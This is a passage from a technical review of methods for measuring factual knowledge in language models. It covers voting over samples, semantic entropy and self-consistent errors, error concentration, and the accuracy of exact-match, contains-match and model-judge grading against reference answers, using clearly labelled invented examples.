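A single recitation scored about three points lower than a direct answer, so the improvement came from combining the recitations. Sun and colleagues did not report a vote over direct answers, which would have shown whether recitation was needed. The gap between the last two rows is larger than the gain from voting. For about a fifth of the questions, the model gave the right answer at least once, but a wrong answer won the vote. For another fifth, none of the recited passages contained the right answer. A vote cannot return an answer that the model never samples, even if the model encodes the fact in Calderon and colleagues' sense.

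Wang and colleagues also report gains on two closed-book tests with PaLM-540B. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 74.2% with one greedy chain of reasoning and 78.4% with voting. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two or more facts, accuracy rose from 28.9% to 33.8%. Some of the HotpotQA gain may reflect better reasoning about the facts rather than better recall.

Results for post-trained models are mixed. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. When the model reasoned before each answer, voting raised accuracy from 67.3% to 72.3% in science and mathematics subjects, and from 71.5% to 74.8% in the humanities. The smaller gain in the humanities is consistent with the idea that voting helps reasoning more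 than recall, but the subject categories don't separate the two well, since the humanities questions include law and philosophy, which also require reasoning.

SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, would be a purer test of recall. Fang and colleagues state that voting does not help on SimpleQA because it tests only factual knowledge, but their results table has no voting score for it. The model answered 1.5% of the questions correctly without voting, so a vote would probably have had few correct answers to choose from.

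In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested five post-trained models on 100 questions selected from BoolQ. They asked for only a yes or no and drew 25 samples per model at temperature 1.

| Model | Average sample (%) | Vote over 25 samples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0 | 79.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8 | 77.0 |
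| Qwen3-235B | 69.9 | 69.9 |

The voting scores have 95% confidence intervals of roughly ±8 to 10 points, so even the gain for GPT-OSS-20B could be due to chance. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that voting brings no consistent improvement. The earlier BoolQ result is compatible with this, because Wang and colleagues had a pretrained model reason before each answer and took a vote across the answers from 40 different chains of reasoning.

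Yes-or-no questions are in one respect the least favourable setting for voting, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues consider them the most favourable. With only two options, all wrong answers are the same, so a correct answer with a probability of 0.4 loses a large vote. A case like Question A, where the correct answer wins because the wrong votes are split among several answers, cannot occur. Their results are good evidence about yes-or-no questions, but they don't show how much voting helps when a model has to name a person or a place.

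### The argument from agreement to knowledge

Suppose that nine of ten samples name Ilse Marand. An evaluator might conclude that the model knows who designed the lighthouse, for the following reasons:

1. The samples are independent, so each one is a fresh piece of evidence.
2. If the model did not know the answer, its wrong answers would scatter over many names.
3. Nothing else about the test, such as the order of the answer options, pushes the samples towards one answer.

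The first premise is true in the narrow sense that, once the model, prompt and temperature are fixed, each sample is a separate random draw. But the samples all come from the same probabilities, so they provide independent evidence about what the model tends to say, not about the lighthouse. Drawing ten samples is more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people who had each visited the archives at Verrin.

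Drawing more samples or raising the temperature does not remove this problem, because voting cannot correct an error that most of the samples share. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compared votes at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 and found that the winning answer changed in only 2.9% of cases. On a set of 35 difficult yes-or-no questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-OSS-120B was right in 11.7% of individual samples and 8.7% of votes.

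The case for knowledge therefore depends mainly on the second premise. If wrong answers usually scatter, a model that repeats itself is probably right.

### Semantic entropy and self-consistent errors

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers scatter. The evaluator samples several answers, groups them by meaning and computes

H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. If all the answers fall into one group, H is 0. More groups of more equal size give a higher value, which researchers use as a warning that the answer may be wrong.

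H is 1.33 for question A, with shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and 0.67 for question B, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4. By this measure the model is more certain about question B, where its most common answer is wrong. Semantic entropy can still work well on average if questions like B are rare.

To test such a warning signal, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right answer, with ties counting as one half. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and random scores average 0.5. For example, if two wrong answers have entropies of 1.2 and 0.3 and two right answers have entropies of 0.5 and 0, three of the four pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC is 0.75.

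Tan and colleagues used this measure to test what happens when a model repeats the same wrong answer. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise. The questions tested factual knowledge and came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions.

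For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 when the wrong answers were inconsistent errors and 0.46 when they were self-consistent ones. Across four models and both sets of questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones.

Much of this drop follows from the definition. When all the samples agree, the entropy is about as low as it can be, so hardly any correct answer can score lower. Other signals also got worse, which is more informative because the definition does not determine their results. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.63 for the model's own token probabilities, from 0.76 to 0.63 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and from 0.92 to 0.79 for a probe trained on its hidden states. Even the hidden-state probe is therefore worse at detecting errors that the model repeats.

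A signal can have an AUROC that looks useful overall even if it does no better than chance on self-consistent errors. For example, if a quarter of the errors on a test were self-consistent and the correct answers were comparable, the two SciQ figures would combine to an AUROC of about 0.25 × 0.46 + 0.75 × 0.88 = 0.78.

Self-consistent errors also make up a larger share of all errors as models grow, so agreement between samples becomes less useful for finding mistakes. Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

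The number of self-consistent errors depends on the sampling settings. A wrong answer needs a probability of about 0.955 to have an even chance of appearing in all 15 samples. With two possible one-token answers, an answer that has a probability of 0.82 at temperature 1 reaches that level at temperature 0.5. An evaluator who sampled at temperature 1 would therefore find fewer self-consistent errors in the same model.

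Tan and colleagues tested only post-trained models. Self-consistent errors could be less common in pretrained models, because Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite earlier work finding that pretrained models can be well calibrated, and other work finding that post-training often makes calibration worse.

### The collision index

Semantic entropy covers all of a model's answers, right and wrong. To test the second premise directly, an evaluator has to look at the wrong answers alone. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, uses a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples for one question are the same. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the index is

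C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

Suppose six of eight samples are wrong. If three of them name one architect, two name another and one names a third, C = (3×2 + 2×1 + 1×0)/(6×5) = 8/30, or 0.27. If five name the same architect and one names another, C = 20/30, or 0.67. The correct answer, with two samples, would lose the vote 3 to 2 in the first case and 5 to 2 in the second.

Althoubi tested whether reasoning before the answer makes errors more concentrated, using the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Users can switch Qwen3's reasoning on or off without changing its parameters, so the comparison avoids the differences in training, and often in size, between a reasoning model and an ordinary one. Althoubi ran both versions on five benchmarks, with eight samples per question at temperature 0.6.

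None of the five benchmarks isolates factual recall. Three of them (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) consist of mathematics problems with free-form answers. The other two are multiple-choice tests that mix knowledge with reasoning. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro has ten options per question.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
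|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The collision index was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. The chance of this would be 1 in 1,024 if reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, but they are not fully independent because they involve the same two models. Althoubi therefore gives more weight to both models showing the same pattern on all five benchmarks.

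Another explanation is that the two modes fail on different questions. With reasoning on, a model makes fewer mistakes, and the questions it still gets wrong may be ones with a particularly tempting wrong answer. Althoubi repeated the analysis using only questions on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. One comparison had too few such questions. The other nine all differed in the same direction, with a median difference of 0.12, compared with 0.13 in the original analysis.

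The multiple-choice results count against the second premise even with reasoning off. If a model spread its errors evenly, two wrong answers would match a third of the time on GPQA-Diamond and a ninth of the time on MMLU-Pro, but they matched about 60% of the time on both. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that errors can also concentrate on one answer in mathematics. On the MATH benchmark, when the most common answer was wrong, it accounted for 65–87% of all wrong responses. On harder problems from the AIME competition, the range was 20–63%.

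Reasoning makes errors more concentrated, which should make voting less useful, but it also makes them rarer. Althoubi found that fewer than half of the samples were right on 37% of questions with reasoning off and 14% with reasoning on. On the other questions, the vote is nearly always correct. The two effects roughly cancel. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of using one cut the error rate by about a quarter, both for models that reasoned and for those that did not.

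Within the difficult group, the vote was still correct on 9.8% of questions for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. Concentrated errors would produce a difference in this direction, but with so few questions it could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

The study covers post-trained models answering mathematics and exam questions, and pretrained models have no equivalent of the reasoning switch. An evaluator of factual recall can still use the collision index, because it requires only graded samples and a way to group the wrong ones.

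### Option order and guessing

The third premise can fail on multiple-choice questions, because a model that favours option B will choose it consistently regardless of its content. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding in which the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29% when the options were shuffled.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues isolated such preferences by removing the question. They gave models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and asked for A, B, C or D each time. No choice was correct, yet some pairs of different models agreed more than expected by chance, with correlations of up to 0.35. The researchers attribute this to biases the models share. When sampling from one model, reordering the options between samples again helps, provided that each vote counts for an option's content instead of its letter.

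Guessing puts a separate limit on what agreement can show. A warning signal may separate known answers from wrong guesses perfectly, but it cannot tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. With known share K, accuracy a and k options, as in the guessing correction, its AUROC therefore cannot exceed

K/a + ½(1 − K)/(ka).

The first term is the share of correct answers that the model knows, and the second is half the share that are lucky guesses. Althoubi applies the formula to Gemma-3-12B, which scored 38.6% on GPQA-Diamond. The guessing correction gives K = 18.1%, so 53% of the correct answers were lucky guesses. The ceiling is then 0.735, so the observed AUROC of 0.605 for agreement is closer to the maximum than it looks. For free-form answers, lucky guesses are rare and the ceiling is close to 1.

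### Abstaining when samples disagree

Agreement can still be useful despite the evidence against the second premise. Wang and colleagues found that agreement correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, and the AUROC values of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors come from factual questions. One could therefore address the objections by using agreement only to decide when to withhold an answer.

*Do I Really Know?* describes such a rule under the name self-consistency, although the rule doesn't choose the answer by vote. The model gives one answer at temperature 0 and k more at temperature 1. The system returns the original answer if at least half of the k samples support it, and otherwise abstains.

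This rule does badly on both example questions. With ten samples, it returns the right answer to question A only 37% of the time, because that answer's support averages 40%. It returns the wrong answer to question B 83% of the time. Raising the threshold would block more wrong answers of this kind, but also more right ones. No threshold would catch a self-consistent error, where all the samples agree on the same wrong answer.

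When a model can abstain, its accuracy depends on whether unanswered questions are counted. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 54 right is 90% accurate on the questions it answers and 54% accurate overall. An evaluator measuring knowledge needs to report both figures, because the 40 unanswered questions may include some that the model would usually get right.

### Weighting the votes

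Another proposal is to give confident answers more weight in the vote. Althoubi tested seven ways of doing this across eight models and five benchmarks, 280 combinations in all. After correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer in 98.5% of cases, so weighting could rarely help. Wang and colleagues found a similar result on GSM8K, where weighting each answer by its length-adjusted probability gave 74.1%, against 74.4% for the plain vote.

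Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried the surprisingly popular rule, which is designed for questions that the majority gets wrong. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the rule picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted. In their example, respondents are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The 80% who say yes expect 95% of people to say yes, while the 20% who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction is therefore 92% for "yes" and 8% for "no". Since "no" gets 20% of the votes, the rule picks it.

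The rule depends on an informed minority that can foresee the majority's mistake. Samples from a single model have no such minority, because they all come from the same parameters. On BoolQ, the rule scored from 1 point below to 6 points above the average sample, and the differences were again within the margin of error.

### Checking with a second model

A second model could help if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues looked at the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. They then built a detector that feeds the first model's answer into a second model and trains a probe on the second model's hidden states. The final score is

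(1 − λ) × (score from the first model's probe) + λ × (score from the second model's probe),

with λ chosen on separate validation questions. For self-consistent errors by Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, adding the second model raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. The gain was similar when they trained the probes on one set of questions and tested them on the other.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues pooled the samples of all five of their models, giving 125 votes per question, and still found no method that consistently improved accuracy. On 53% of the MATH questions that several models got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer.

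The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Tan and colleagues used questions with many possible wrong answers and counted an error as shared only if the other model made it consistently. In a yes-or-no test, any two models that are both wrong have made the same mistake. The methods also differ, since the probe is trained on examples labelled right or wrong, whereas a pooled vote uses no correct answers. For free answers to factual questions, the result from Tan and colleagues is more relevant.

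A second model's contribution to checking answers is not evidence of what the first model knows. When Tan and colleagues checked Qwen2.5-7B's answers on SciQ with the larger Qwen2.5-72B, the best value of λ was 1, so the final score did not use the smaller model's hidden states. The check works because the larger model has information that the smaller one lacks, and it fails where the larger model is also mistaken. The evaluator needs a source outside both models, such as a reference answer, to find out whether the answer a model's samples agree on is correct.

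## Grading answers against a reference answer

When a test has reference answers, the grader only has to decide whether each answer agrees with its reference, and does not need to know the facts. The choice of grader can still change the score greatly. On one set of 400 quiz questions, a chat model scored 0.25% with one common grading method and 56.5% with human graders.

### Exact match, contains match and model judges

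Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference, usually ignoring capitalization. Contains match accepts any answer that includes the reference. A model judge is a language model that receives the question, the reference and the answer, and labels the answer correct or incorrect.

The table applies all three to invented answers about the lighthouse at Verrin. The only reference answer is "Ilse Marand", and in this example Marand took the name Koss when she married. The last column assumes a judge that follows the guidelines Thakur and colleagues gave their human graders. Such a judge rejects answers that are less specific than the reference, and accepts extra detail unless it is wrong or conflicts with the rest of the answer.

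| Answer | Exact match | Contains match | Careful judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ilse Koss (née Marand)" | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| "One of the Marand family" | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| "Probably Ilse Marand, but I'm not certain" | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| "Ilse Marand or Oskar Dell" | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| "Ilse Marand", then a new quiz question about the town hall | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |

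Exact match scores this set at 0%. Contains match and the careful judge both score it at 60%, although they grade two of the five answers differently. The guidelines don't cover hedges, so another careful judge might reject the third answer.

Exact match rejects the last answer only because no stop sequence cut off the stray text. With contains match, stray text can also make a wrong answer pass. If the model answers "Oskar Dell" and then generates another question that mentions Ilse Marand, contains match accepts the wrong answer.

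### Partial answers and refusals

Grading answers only as correct or incorrect puts refusals and false claims in the same category. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses three labels to separate them. Its test has 1,064 short questions about local culture in 11 language groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro judges whether each answer contains the meaning of the reference answer. A second pass divides the failures into wrong answers, which make a concrete false claim, and non-answers, such as refusals and vague background.

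These labels allow several scores. Let CO be the share of all answers that are correct, and CGA the share of correct answers among attempts, which leaves out the non-answers. The test ranks models by the harmonic mean of the two:

F = 2 × CO × CGA / (CO + CGA).

| Model | Correct (%) | Non-answer (%) | Wrong (%) | Correct among attempts (%) | F (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 | 46.6 | 51.8 | 50.9 |
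| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 17.8 | 34.1 | 58.5 | 52.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 21.7 | 64.5 | 49.0 |

Of these three models, GPT-5.4 gives the most correct answers, Claude Opus 4.7 is right most often when it attempts an answer, and Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest F. Subtracting the wrong answers from the correct ones would put Claude Opus 4.7 first, with 17.8 points against 14.0 and 3.5 for the other two.

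When a pretrained model doesn't answer a question, it has more likely continued the text in some other way than refused, because every example question in its prompt is followed by an answer. Leaving those cases out would make the model look more accurate than it is, so the share of all questions answered correctly is the safer main figure.

Tests also differ in how they score partial answers. Thakur and colleagues' guidelines mark "one of the Marand family" as incorrect. In MSQA, an incomplete answer without a false claim counts as a non-answer, so CGA excludes it. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a grader, FactForm, that gives such an answer about 0.85 when its evidence is inconclusive, and gives about 0.6 to an answer that names only some of several requested items.

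Some graders can also mark an answer as undecided. Feng and colleagues examined four earlier graders and found that 79–89% of the answers marked this way were correct, so dropping them discards mostly correct answers.

### How closely judges match human graders

Thakur and colleagues tested graders on answers from both pretrained and chat models. Nine models answered the same 400 TriviaQA questions: Llama 2 in three sizes and Mistral 7B, each in a pretrained and a chat version, and GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers graded the answers with eleven post-trained language models, exact match and contains match, and compared the verdicts with human ones. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results for individual grading models are now mainly of historical interest.

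To check the human standard, three people graded the same 1,200 answers. On average, each agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. The researchers considered this agreement high enough to use one human grader per answer for the rest of the study.

Percentage agreement can flatter a judge when most answers are correct. Human graders accepted 91.5% of GPT-4 Turbo's answers, so a judge that accepted everything would agree with them 91.5% of the time. Thakur and colleagues therefore also report Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement:

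π = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. With two possible verdicts, pₑ = c² + (1 − c)², where c is the share of answers a grader accepts, averaged over the two graders. For the judge that accepts everything, c is 0.9575 and pₑ is 0.919, so π is −0.04.

The human graders had a π of 0.96. The best judges, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo, reached 0.87 or 0.88. Llama 3 8B agreed with the human graders on more than 80% of answers but had a π of only 0.59.

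The table shows how far selected graders' scores were from those of human graders, in percentage points. The last column gives Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 if a grader ranks the exam-takers in the same order as the human graders.

| Grader | Four pretrained exam-takers | Five post-trained exam-takers | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | −2.0 to −1.3 | −4.3 to +2.5 | 0.98 |
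| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.5 to +1.5 | −0.5 to +8.3 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3 70B | +1.8 to +2.8 | +1.0 to +7.5 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | +6.8 to +10.0 | +4.8 to +18.3 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | +7.8 to +13.5 | +5.8 to +26.3 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2B | +7.5 to +17.3 | −15.5 to +2.5 | 0.71 |
| Contains match | −15.8 to −11.8 | −21.5 to −10.3 | 0.99 |
| Exact match | −20.0 to −12.3 | −56.3 to −32.0 | 0.67 |

Thakur and colleagues conclude that even the best judges can be up to 5 points off the human score. But in their full results, the two big Llama judges overrated the chat version of Llama 2 13B by 7.5 and 8.3 points. On the pretrained models, all three of the best judges were within 3 points.

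Contains match gave scores that were far too low, but it ranked the models almost perfectly because it rejected a similar share of each model's correct answers. The models were also easy to rank, since their scores from human graders ranged from 56% to 91.5%. Contains match is less useful for measuring the size of a difference. GPT-4 Turbo led the pretrained Llama 2 70B by 7.8 points under human grading, but by 2 points under contains match.

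Exact match is especially misleading when one model is pretrained and the other is not. It gave Llama 2 13B 56% in its pretrained version and 0.25% in its chat version. The human scores were 72.8% and 56.5%, so most of the apparent gap came from the wording of the chat model's answers. (One of the published exact-match scores must be wrong, or come from different text. The pretrained Mistral 7B has 59.5% with exact match and 57.3% with contains match, which should accept every exact match.)

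Even with human grading, the pretrained version did better in all four pairs. On about 14% of questions, the pretrained version of Llama 2 70B was right and the chat version was wrong, while the reverse was true on 2.5%. Asked which British artist made *The First Real Target*, the pretrained version correctly named Peter Blake and the chat version named Patrick Caulfield. Thakur and colleagues suggest that chat training removed some knowledge. But the prompts may also have failed to elicit knowledge the chat version still has, a problem Harmon and colleagues warn about.

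### Which answers judges get wrong

Judge models caught wrong names far more often than vague answers. In a manual analysis of answers from Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of those that named the wrong person or thing, and Llama 3 70B rejected 97%. They rejected only 34% and 23% of the answers that were too vague. Thakur and colleagues give the example of a question about the five Tudor monarchs, where the answer had "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" instead of "Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I". Many readers would accept that answer, so part of this failure is a disagreement about how specific an answer must be.

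The researchers also gave the judges the answer "Yes" or "Sure" to every question, and Llama 2 70B accepted a significant number of these answers. Some judges rejected answers copied word for word from the reference list. Smaller judges changed their verdicts when the references were reordered, and were more likely to accept an answer if the matching reference came early. An evaluator can run these checks on any judge without human labels, because the right verdicts are known in advance.

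Most judges erred towards accepting answers. Thakur and colleagues model each judge as giving the right verdict with probability P_c and otherwise accepting the answer with probability P₊, whether or not the answer is correct. Llama 3 70B had a P_c of 0.87 and a P₊ of 0.90, so it would accept about 99% of correct answers (0.87 + 0.13 × 0.90) and about 12% of wrong ones (0.13 × 0.90). By the same calculation, Llama 2 70B would accept almost 100% of correct answers and 34% of wrong ones.

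The researchers compared four prompts of about 45 to 300 tokens, from a bare request for a verdict to detailed guidelines with examples. As the instructions got longer, the three best judges agreed slightly more with people, while the others agreed less.

### Newer judges and the choice of prompt

Judges have improved since then. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested 60 judge designs, combining ten recent models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge was given the reference answers and graded the same 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and reducing the reasoning effort made almost no difference.

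This average depends partly on how the researchers decided which verdicts were right. If at least 90% of the designs agreed on an answer, the majority verdict became the correct label. All 60 designs agreed on 429 answers and at least 90% of them agreed on another 124, so people decided only the remaining 47. Average accuracy therefore could not have fallen below about 90%, even if every judge had been wrong about all 47. If all the judges made the same error, it would also count as a correct verdict.

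On the 47 ambiguous answers, where judges disagreed, the judges' average accuracy was 64.4%, ranging from 33.7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 81.4% for gpt-oss-120b. The published error counts imply that at least 31 of these answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected all 47 would have been right at least 66% of the time, which is above the judges' average.

The prompts changed the kind of mistake more than the number of mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measure leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. Leniency fell from 81% with the shortest prompt to 52% with the longest. The table gives these shares as counts out of 12,000 verdicts per prompt, along with the effect on the exam-taker's measured accuracy.

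| Prompt | Judge accuracy (%) | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Effect on score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instruction only | 96.6 | 330 | 76 | +2.1 |
| With short guidance and examples | 96.8 | 283 | 103 | +1.5 |
| With detailed rules and more examples | 96.0 | 249 | 226 | +0.2 |

The longest prompt led to the most errors, but they nearly cancelled out, so the average score was closest to the truth. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend simple prompts because accuracy hardly changes, but an evaluator who mainly needs the exam-taker's overall score might prefer the longest one. The errors nearly cancelled out on average across ten models, though not for every model. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge, the longest prompt replaced an overestimate of 1.1 points with an underestimate of 2.8.

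Chen and colleagues checked their judge against human annotators rather than other judges. The annotators graded 600 answers in nine languages, and the judge agreed with them on 98%, ranging from 95.5% in Malay to 100% in Thai. With about 67 answers per language, one verdict changes a language's figure by 1.5 points, so the differences between languages mean little.

The check also covered self-preference, because the judge was one of the models under test. The judge correctly graded 98.0% of its own answers, 98.5% of GPT-5.4's and 97.5% of Claude Opus 4.6's, which shows no sign of self-preference. A 2% error rate could still move a score by up to 2 points if every error went the same way, and the published check does not report how many errors went each way.

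### Incomplete and outdated references

If a reference answer is wrong or leaves out a correct answer, grading can mismeasure knowledge even when the judge compares every answer with the reference perfectly. The human check in MSQA would not detect this, since the annotators also decided whether each answer contained the reference. MSQA's writers required each question to have a single, unchanging answer and checked that answer against sources, which should make these problems rarer.

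Feng and colleagues measured the problem in EVOUNA, a collection of answers by five older systems to questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. EVOUNA's labels depend on agreement with the reference answers. Two annotators looked up the facts for 400 answers without seeing the references, and a third settled disagreements. After weighting for how they had chosen the 400 answers, the researchers estimated that about 30% of the answers EVOUNA marks incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4% of the answers it marks correct were wrong.

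At these rates, a model with a reference-based score of 60% would have a true score of nearly 70%. The rates will differ for other tests and models, but incomplete references tend to make scores underestimate a model's knowledge.

One example question is which city is the largest in Ohio. The reference list has Cleveland, which was once correct, but the system answered Columbus, which is correct today. Such a question is awkward for a pretrained model even with an updated reference, because the model's training text may contain both answers from different years. Stating the date in the question would avoid this problem.

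These errors also affect the calibration measures from the section on what it means to know a fact. In a pilot with two models, Feng and colleagues used exact-match labels to choose adjustments to each model's stated confidence. The adjustments improved the Brier score by 0.239 under those labels but worsened it by 0.103 under human labels for the same 141 answers. Exact match had rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so justified confidence looked like overconfidence. If a system withheld answers with less than 80% confidence, using the adjusted confidence would make it give 57 fewer correct answers per 100 and only 8 fewer wrong ones. In a repeat with new questions, the Brier score under human labels worsened by only 0.017, which could have been due to chance.

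### Alias lists

The simplest remedy is to list more acceptable answers, as TriviaQA does. For the first cricketer to score 10,000 Test runs, its list includes "Sunil Gavaskar", "SM Gavaskar" and "Gavaskar". Adding "Ilse Koss" to the Verrin list would help in the same way.

But lists of reference answers cannot include every correct wording. In Thakur and colleagues' study, contains match underestimated the pretrained models by 12 to 16 points, even with TriviaQA's lists. Adding answers to a list also doesn't fix the wrong ones already in it. Feng and colleagues audited the lists for 52 questions in their pilot and found 38 acceptable and 11 partly wrong. They could not settle the other three.

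### Giving the judge extra facts

FactForm, the grader by Feng and colleagues, searches Wikipedia for evidence beyond the reference answer. A language model writes up to three queries from the question alone, and a second call turns the results into a short note. Neither step uses the answer being graded, so that answer cannot influence the evidence.

A judge then fills in a form, recording whether the answer commits to one candidate and how that candidate relates to the references. If the answer matches a reference, the judge does not consult the note. Otherwise the judge follows the note, using its own knowledge only when the note doesn't cover the answer. The judge also checks for a false statement about what the question asks. A program converts the form into a score, which makes up 90% of the result. The other 10% is the judge's overall estimate that the answer is correct.

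The researchers compared FactForm with eight other graders on the EVOUNA answers, and the table shows four of them. BEM is a model trained to recognise equivalent answers, and the binary judge is a language model that sees only the references. For graders that give partial scores, the first two columns show the average credit given to wrong answers and withheld from correct ones. Balanced error is the average of those two columns.

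| Grader | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) | Balanced error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0 | 82.1 | 41.6 |
| Contains match | 5.8 | 28.4 | 17.1 |
| BEM | 39.5 | 15.3 | 27.4 |
| Binary judge | 2.7 | 19.8 | 11.2 |
| FactForm | 7.3 | 8.2 | 7.7 |

FactForm rejected fewer than half as many correct answers as the binary judge, but it accepted more wrong ones. About half the answers in the sample were marked correct in EVOUNA. On a test where most answers match a reference, the binary judge would reject a smaller share of correct answers, so FactForm would have less room to improve on it.

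The facts in the note account for only part of the improvement. Giving the same note to the binary judge lowered its balanced error from 11.2% to 9.5%, about halfway to FactForm's. A loosely worded note can also cause grading errors. For the question of which number on the Beaufort scale is a gale, the reference answer is 8, but the note listed both 8 and 9 as gales, so FactForm accepted the wrong answer 9.

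FactForm's advantage also depends on the judge model. The main results use DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm's balanced error was 7.1% on the 285 answers that every grader scored, compared with 5.0–5.1% for judges that saw only the references, though the differences could be due to chance. FactForm also cost about four times as much per answer as an ordinary model judge. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the extra cost may not be worthwhile when the references are complete and current.

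### Panels of judges

A panel takes the majority verdict of several judges. If three judges each misjudged 10% of answers, independently of one another, the majority would be wrong on 2.8%. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend combining two or three different models. In their tests, which used ratings of sentences for sentiment and toxicity, averaging three judges' ratings reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35–37%. They did not test majority votes on whether factual answers are correct.

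Taking a vote among judges is likely to help less with factual answers when the judges make the same mistake. On the 47 ambiguous answers, 78% of the judges' errors were acceptances of a wrong answer, so lenient judges could often outvote a strict one. Voting over a model's own samples has the same weakness.

Incomplete references produce this kind of shared error. Feng and colleagues had 26 answers that were labeled incorrect based on the references but that their annotators judged correct. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. Adding more judges with the same reference list would do little to correct the scores of such answers.

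## Naive and expert judges on questions about a text

When a judge must choose between two answers without a reference answer, its accuracy depends largely on whether it can read the text that the question is about. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models chose correctly 48% of the time without the text and 92.5% with it.

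Researchers mostly use this design to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. It is also useful for measuring factual knowledge, because a judge's score without the text shows how well the judge can do from memory and guesswork.

### Access to the text and strength of the judge

A naive judge is given only the question and the candidate answers, while an expert judge is also given the full text. The terms refer to this difference in access and not to capability, so a small model with the text is an expert judge, and even the most capable model available is a naive judge without it.

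An experiment can vary a judge's access to the text separately from the judge's strength. For example, a hypothetical test might ask two-choice questions about a history of Verrin, including whether Ilse Marand or Oskar Dell designed the lighthouse. The scores in this table are invented.

| Judge | Without the history | With the history |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 50% | 75% |
| Stronger model | 55% | 95% |

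Each row shows the effect of access to the history, which is 25 points for the weaker model and 40 for the stronger one. Each column shows the effect of model strength, which is small without the history because there is little to reason about. Comparing only the weaker model without the history to the stronger model with it would show a gap of 45 points, but not how much of that gap came from access.

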